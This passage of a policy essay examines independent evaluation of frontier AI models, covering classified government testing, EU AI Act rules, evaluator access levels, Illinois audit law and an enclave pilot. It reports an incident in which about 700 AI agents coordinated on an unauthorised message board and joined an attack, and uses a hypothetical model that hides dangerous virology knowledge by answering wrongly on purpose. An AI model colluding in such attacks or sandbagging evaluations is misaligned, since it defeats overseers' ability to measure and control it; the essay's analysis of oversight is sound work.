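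None of this applies to the names of the agencies involved, how long a review takes or how mistakes are corrected. Officials may have other reasons for keeping these secret. The government argues, for example, that the names of trusted partners come from companies' confidential customer lists. That is a reason to protect some names, but a poor one for withholding the criteria used to choose partners.

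### Knowledge in a second closed group

Classified testing breaks the developer's monopoly in one sense, because someone else has seen the model. But the new group can have an epistemic monopoly of its own. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside party to catch errors. Koppl described a similar monopoly in testing and interpretation in crime laboratories.

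The agencies have interests too. The NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as defending American ones, and it has sometimes kept a software flaw secret in order to use it. One such flaw leaked in 2017, and hackers soon used it to spread the WannaCry malware around the world. A model that is very good at finding flaws is valuable to the NSA. A presidential memorandum signed three days after the order directs national security agencies to give their staff broad access to the most advanced models. The government is therefore testing products it wants to use, which could make it too lenient with a favoured supplier, or too eager to delay a public release while it has the model to itself.

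Legislators can find it hard to challenge what they hear in classified briefings. Members of Congress may attend because of their office, but they often can't bring an aide and can't describe the evidence to a university professor afterwards. In 2003, after a briefing on a secret NSA surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and, without advice, felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the programme. A briefing on a frontier model would probably be harder to follow, because even specialists disagree about what a low test score means.

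A briefing can also make criticism harder. A legislator who has heard the evidence and thinks a company's model is too dangerous may not be able to say why. A legislator who hasn't heard it can speak freely, but officials can answer that the critic doesn't know the facts.

Finally, other researchers can't repeat a classified test. If the NSA found that a model was below its threshold because a software fault had cut off the model's commands, an outsider couldn't notice the mistake. Such mistakes also happen in open testing, but there people outside the original team can find them. Protect Democracy adds that independent evaluators cannot know whether the government tests for the kind of behaviour seen in the Hugging Face breach, so they may duplicate its work or skip tests they wrongly assume it has run.

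The investigation of that breach also shows that security matters need not always stay secret. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis. They drew on about 1,300 transcripts to describe how some 1,200 agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI still controlled what the investigators could see, but other researchers could at least challenge the investigators' reasoning.

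### Summaries, cleared experts and expiry dates

The agencies could fix some of these problems without publishing their tests. They could release a summary of which checkpoint they tested, for how long, what kind of ability they measured, whether the model crossed the threshold and how confident they were. Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes more than this about some models' hacking abilities. The order provides for sharing assessments with "researchers as appropriate", so the White House could begin without a new order.

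However, a summary doesn't let anyone check the work. To make that possible, the Federation of American Scientists proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict work for private clients, so they don't depend on AI companies. But much of their money comes from the Defense Department, so it would be easier for them to contradict Anthropic than to contradict the NSA. A panel would be more convincing if it also included academics with security clearances and stable jobs elsewhere.

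The government tried something similar with cryptography in 1993, when it let five outside experts examine Skipjack, a secret NSA encryption algorithm. They reported publicly that they saw no significant risk of anyone breaking it by a shortcut. After the NSA declassified the algorithm in 1998, academic researchers soon broke a version with 31 of its 32 rounds, but not the full one. The panel's conclusion held up, though by a smaller margin than outsiders might have guessed.

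But the panel's first report covered only the algorithm. In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T experimented with a device that used Skipjack and found a way to defeat the feature meant to let the government decrypt messages. Cleared experts can answer the question they are given well and still miss a problem in the surrounding system. For a frontier model, that system would include the filters, tools and the company's monitoring.

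Expiry dates on secrecy would help later researchers check old judgements. Under US rules, officials who classify a document normally set a date for releasing it, and the default is ten years if they can't choose an earlier one. Ten years is too long for a test of an AI model, which may be out of use within two. On the AI Security Institute's hacking tasks, the best downloadable models are months behind the best closed ones. Once anyone can download a model with the same ability, keeping the closed model's earlier score secret protects little. Agencies could therefore release most scores after a year or so, and keep the test questions and anything about foreign attackers secret for longer.

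Congress can also ask for testimony in public, as the Senate did in September 2026. Two House subcommittees held an open hearing on AI, quantum computing and cybersecurity in December 2025. The transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), includes the witnesses' statements and written questions that members sent afterwards to Logan Graham of Anthropic, Royal Hansen of Google and others. Anyone can compare such testimony with a company's later conduct, and a rival or former employee can dispute it. But witnesses choose their words for the public and can decline to discuss secrets. Congress would make better use of open and closed sessions if it held the open hearing first, then a closed session on a short list of unanswered questions.

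### Two warnings about cryptography

Two announcements around the start of December 2026 allow a fairly direct comparison of open and secret evidence, because both concerned cryptographic discoveries that AI companies had reported.

Anthropic published the first set of results on 30 November. An internal Claude model had studied lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. New encryption standards use lattices because they should resist quantum computers. The model found a quantum attack on certain lattice problems whose running time is "quasi-polynomial", meaning that it grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger. Such an attack can still be impractical. For example, if a problem of size *n* takes *n* to the power log₂*n* steps, a problem of size 1,024 takes

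1,024^10 = 2^100 steps

which is more than 10^30. (This formula illustrates the idea and is not the published attack's running time.)

Before publishing the work, Anthropic showed it to the US government and to a panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The panel found that the attack did not break the two main US standards based on lattices, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but expected the attack to improve. The proofs are computer-checked, so readers don't have to trust Anthropic or the panel about the mathematics.

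Two days later, the NSA, CISA and ONCD warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They did not name the systems. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

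| | Anthropic's lattice results | The discoveries behind the official warning |
|---|---|---|
| What the public received | Four papers with computer-checked proofs | A statement that the discoveries exist |
| Who made the discovery | An internal Claude model | Not stated; several AI companies disclosed the discoveries |
| Who can assess it | Anyone with the skill | The companies, government agencies and anyone they choose to tell |
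| Known effect | A weaker long-term case for some lattice methods | An unspecified effect on some current systems |

Britain's cybersecurity agency has since said that the two sets of findings are separate. It is less certain whether AI made the undisclosed discoveries. The joint statement referred to "problem-solving capabilities" with implications for cryptography, which strongly suggests that AI at least helped. But the agencies wrote only that AI companies had disclosed the discoveries, and human researchers at those companies could have made some of them. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption.

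The secrecy is easy to defend if the discoveries lead to a usable attack on systems that people can't replace quickly. The warning also gave operators a useful step to take without knowing the details. Spies can collect encrypted messages now and read them years later, so there was already a good case for switching to post-quantum cryptography early. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies supported a faster switch. It is unclear whether the companies had seen the discoveries or favoured the switch anyway.

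The guidance that came with the warning gave outsiders only weak clues. The NSA told operators to remove several older encryption methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but it had never approved those methods for national security systems. It also temporarily accepted RSA, a widely used older method, with larger keys. This may mean that the NSA considers large RSA keys safe for now, but the advice might just reflect existing policy. The NSA's transition plan already included a 1 January deadline (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

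The secrecy makes it harder to decide how to switch. Many of the recommended replacements use lattices, and Anthropic's results had just reduced confidence in some of those. A bank's security team can read the lattice papers and the panel's assessment to judge how worried to be about the new methods, but it can't do this for the old ones. The team can reduce the risk by encrypting data with an old and a new method together, so an attacker has to break both, but it can't tell how much protection the old method still adds.

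## Laws that require developers to admit auditors and researchers

Outside evaluators have mostly seen what a company or a government chose to show them, and either could withdraw that access. The European Union and Illinois have passed laws that give some outsiders a firmer right of access, but parts of these laws are weaker, or further from taking effect, than they sound.

| Measure | What it provides | Status in early December 2026 |
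|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models must test them and reduce serious risks | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories bring in outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Published July 2025, voluntary |
| AI Office's evaluation power | Developers must give access on demand | Detailed rules in force since 10 August 2026 |
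| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers hire an independent auditor every year | Signed July 2026, audits from January 2028 |
| Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act | Large platforms give data to approved researchers | Fully usable since October 2025, not written for AI models |

### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the EU market. Developers must evaluate these models, but the Act lets them use either internal or external testing. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2504080025*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, used this choice to argue that outside assessment should be voluntary.

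The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commits companies that sign it to having a model tested by qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, before it goes on the market. The tests cover at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the EU AI Act, but they can show compliance in other ways.

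A signatory can go without outside evaluators in two cases:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. It must score no higher on quick benchmarks, create no materially different risk scenarios and have no known differences that would make it more dangerous.
- The company searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

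These exceptions are sensible in principle, since a minor update doesn't need a full round of outside tests. But the company decides for itself whether a model is similar enough, and a model could match its predecessor on quick benchmarks while being more likely to deceive people. The company does have to justify its decision to the AI Office.

Under the Code, evaluators should get "adequate" access, including a model's internals, chains of thought and versions without safeguards "as appropriate". The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, so a company and an evaluator could easily disagree about what a particular test requires. The guidance on time is clearer, at 20 business days or more for most tests. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released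 about two months after the Code came out.

The Code is stronger on what happens after release. Signatories promise some independent evaluators free access to the model, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and not to delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. These terms are close to the safe harbour Longpre and colleagues proposed, although the company still selects the evaluators, using criteria it has published.

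The AI Office receives a full report on each model, with at least five random samples from each relevant test. The Office can ask for more samples. If a tenth of the runs had a serious flaw, five samples would have only about a 41% chance of including at least one flawed run (1 − 0.9⁵). The public gets at most a summary, without sensitive commercial details.

### The AI Office's own power

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model without relying on evaluators the company chose. It may do this when the documents it has requested are not enough to determine whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the EU's scientific panel.

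*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand a model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. METR had far less access at Anthropic, where it could not query the unreleased models. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market if there is initial evidence of a violation.

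There is no well-documented case of the Commission using this power yet, and it may struggle to find people to do the work. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must take into account any contracts they have had with a developer in the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire all have recent agreements with OpenAI. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, but it counts against many of the people with the most relevant experience.

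Appointed experts must also keep companies' secrets, so the public may learn little from an evaluation. This secrecy matters less because the Commission, like bank examiners, can act on what it finds.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to define "appropriate" more precisely. They match these levels to the Code's "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative" standards. Each level includes everything in the one below it.

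| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, raw chains of thought, filters on or off | System prompt, dangerous topics in the training data, safeguards and how well they work, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, control over how the model chooses words, the probability of each word, the filters' responses | Detailed methods of internal tests, settings used in the released product | At least 20 business days |
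| AL3 | Reading and changing the model's internal states, fine-tuning towards any goal, direct access to the filters | Detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

The earlier example of 200 questions about laboratory work on a dangerous virus can show what each level adds. Trained virologists answer 40% of them correctly. Suppose the model could answer 60% correctly but has learned to give wrong answers on this subject. The numbers are again illustrative.

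**AL1.** The helpful-only version answers every question and gets 35% right. Its chain of thought looks like an honest attempt, so the evaluator would probably report, wrongly, that the model is no better than a virologist.

**AL2.** The evaluator fine-tunes the model on 100 other virology questions with correct answers, and its score rises to 55%. A hundred examples can't teach much virology, so the model probably knew the material already. The evaluator now has good evidence that the model is dangerous, but may not know why it withheld the answers.

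**AL3.** The evaluator compares the model's internal states when it withholds an answer with its states when it makes an honest mistake. If the two differ, the evaluator can look for the same pattern when the model answers questions on other subjects. The training data might also show how the model learned to withhold answers. These methods are still unreliable, so finding nothing would not prove that the model was honest.

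Deeper access matters most when a result looks reassuring. If the model had scored 60% at AL1, the evaluator could have raised the alarm without it.

Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 today. When they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access, which includes a model's internal states, on a closed model. Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI has since come closer to that kind of access.

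### Illinois's audits

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). For the bill, SB 315, LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The audit requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Developers don't need an office in Illinois to be covered, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the law reaches effectively every major frontier developer in the world.

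From January 2028, these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an auditor each year to check their compliance. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The company may make the auditor read sensitive material on its premises and forbid notes or copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

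Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The law entitles state officials, like the public, only to a redacted copy, although the attorney general could presumably seek the rest in a lawsuit. This limit is strange, because the state has to decide whether to penalise the company.

The penalties are also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, $3 million is 0.03% of revenue, while the EU could fine the same company up to $300 million, or 3%. Publicity may be a stronger incentive, since customers and investors would notice if an auditor reported serious violations.

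### Compliance with a policy and the danger itself

The law firm Cooley (2026) describes SB 315 as a possible shift from disclosure to outside verification. But the auditor has to verify that the company complies with the law and its own framework, which is different from judging how dangerous a model is.

Suppose a company's framework promises extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50% on a weapons test. Its staff measure a score of 45%, so the company releases the model without the extra safeguards. An auditor can confirm that the staff ran the test and recorded the score honestly, and can correctly report that the company complied with its framework. But an independent evaluator with another month to test the same model might get a score of 60%, or might argue that the 50% threshold was too high.

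The Illinois law requires companies to describe their thresholds but lets them choose the levels. This gives them a reason to promise less, because an auditor could find more broken commitments under an ambitious framework.

Compliance audits can still reveal failures that outsiders usually can't see. An auditor could find that a company's monitors miss some of its internal agents, or that nobody checks whether training has exposed the chain of thought to the reward function. Auditors in other industries have long experience of checking internal controls. Measuring the danger itself is much harder because, as Cotra points out, researchers have no settled way to do it.

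### AVERI's framework and pilot

Audits also differ in how far readers can rely on their conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 with 48 authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this difference clear, whereas Charnock and colleagues' access levels describe what an evaluator receives. Auditors take less on trust at each higher assurance level. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a particular system, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

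The paper came from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage leads. In August, AVERI published a pilot with Google that tackled one narrow obstacle to outside testing. Evaluators want to keep their questions secret, and companies don't want to hand over their weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* explains how the two organisations kept both secret:

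1. They agreed on the code that would run. Each side could hide sensitive parts, provided that those parts used only approved functions with no way to send data out.
2. The hardware produced a signed record of the code, so both sides could check it.
3. The encrypted questions and weights entered a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even its operator should not be able to read.
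4. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered the questions, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.
5. AVERI gave Google a confidential report.

The method added less than 5% to the computing cost, and most of the work went into legal agreements and code review. It could be especially useful for government hacking tests, whose questions need to stay secret. But the pilot didn't fully meet its design, because the parties couldn't inspect all the code and Google's own services verified the signed record. It also used a small, cheap model that fitted on one chip. AVERI and Google published no safety score, so although the public learned about the method, they learned nothing about Gemini. An enclave like this also wouldn't help an auditor who needs to interview staff or understand a training run.

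AVERI accepts API credits from frontier companies but no cash. Brundage has suggested a rule for a larger industry under which "auditees can pay but not select" their auditors, whereas Illinois lets companies both pay and select theirs.

An experiment in another field provides good evidence for Brundage's rule. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment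 alone would achieve. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement about an AI model.

### Researchers' right to platform data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers choose the question they want to study. They can apply to a national regulator for non-public data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. The regulator decides whether they qualify. If a request would expose a platform's trade secrets or seriously weaken its security, the platform can ask for changes to the request.

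Researchers must also make their results available to the public for free. An equivalent right of access for frontier AI would do more to break the epistemic monopoly than confidential inspection, because other scientists could challenge the findings. It would also stop a company from choosing only the researchers and topics it likes.

The record so far is less encouraging. The Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, but researchers could not use this route until the detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. A separate right to publicly visible data started earlier and led to disputes. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. In December, it fined X €120 million for several violations, including obstructing researchers.

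A two-year delay would be much worse in AI, where a company might replace several generations of models in that time. Access would also be harder to supervise. A platform can give a researcher a fixed set of records, but someone studying a frontier model needs to run experiments on it, which uses expensive computing power and could produce dangerous material.

### The federal bills and licences for evaluators

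The US Congress could still replace the state rules. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026), the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

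Licensing evaluators could stop companies from hiring unqualified or unusually lenient ones. But the body that grants licences could exclude critics, and strict entry rules would shrink an already small field. Koppl traced many expert monopolies to such rules. Requiring evaluators to disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, and assigning them independently, would give much of the benefit with less risk. Illinois requires evaluators to be competent but does not require them to hold a licence.

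SB 315 lets developers comply by following a federal law instead, but only if that law requires audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. Congress could avoid this condition by overriding the state law.

### Compulsion and voluntary access

Compulsory access is harder to withdraw than voluntary access. Anthropic could drop METR's check on computing power halfway through an assessment, but a company that did the same to the AI Office would risk a fine. Legal requirements also cover developers that would never volunteer. If every large developer must have an audit, readers can infer something from a missing report, whereas they could infer nothing from a developer's absence from METR's four-company report.

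Cost is a weak objection for companies of this size. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI uses about two person-years of work. Even at $500,000 per person-year, a similar audit would cost $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that the Illinois law covers. The company's staff would also have to spend time on the audit, but that seems affordable too.

The shortage of auditors is more serious. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that there is no standard method, no recognised class of auditors and no agreement on what counts as evidence, as Tech Jacks Solutions reports. Some rough arithmetic suggests that numbers alone aren't the main problem. If ten developers each released three models a year, and three people spent 20 business days testing each model for each of the Code's four main risks, the work would take

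10 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 20 = 7,200 working days

or about 33 full-time people. Britain's AI Security Institute alone has a technical staff of more than 100. But few people are expert in both frontier models and a subject like virology, and much of the work would arrive just before releases. Illinois lawmakers moved the start of the law's main duties from 2027 to 2028, and Capitol News Illinois reports that they also clarified auditors' qualifications after Anthropic and others raised concerns. The extra year is useful if companies and auditors spend it on trial audits.

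The biggest danger is probably that audits become box-ticking. An Illinois auditor has to report whether a company "substantially complied", and the auditor and company may settle for the cheapest report that answers that question. METR wasn't following a legal template when it called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate. Employees may also speak less freely to an auditor whose findings could lead to a penalty. Some companies will be tempted to stop at the legal minimum, although the law doesn't prevent deeper voluntary work.

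More access also means more opportunities for leaks, as METR's security incidents show. Enclaves and reading rooms reduce this risk, and the EU and Illinois both allow security conditions. But these precautions can also make auditing harder, because an auditor who can't take notes will find it harder to notice that two documents contradict each other.

Timing limits both laws. The Code's full assessment is due before a model goes on the market, so a model used only inside the company may never trigger it. Illinois requires companies to manage the risks of internal use, but an annual audit may examine a model months after the company has replaced it.
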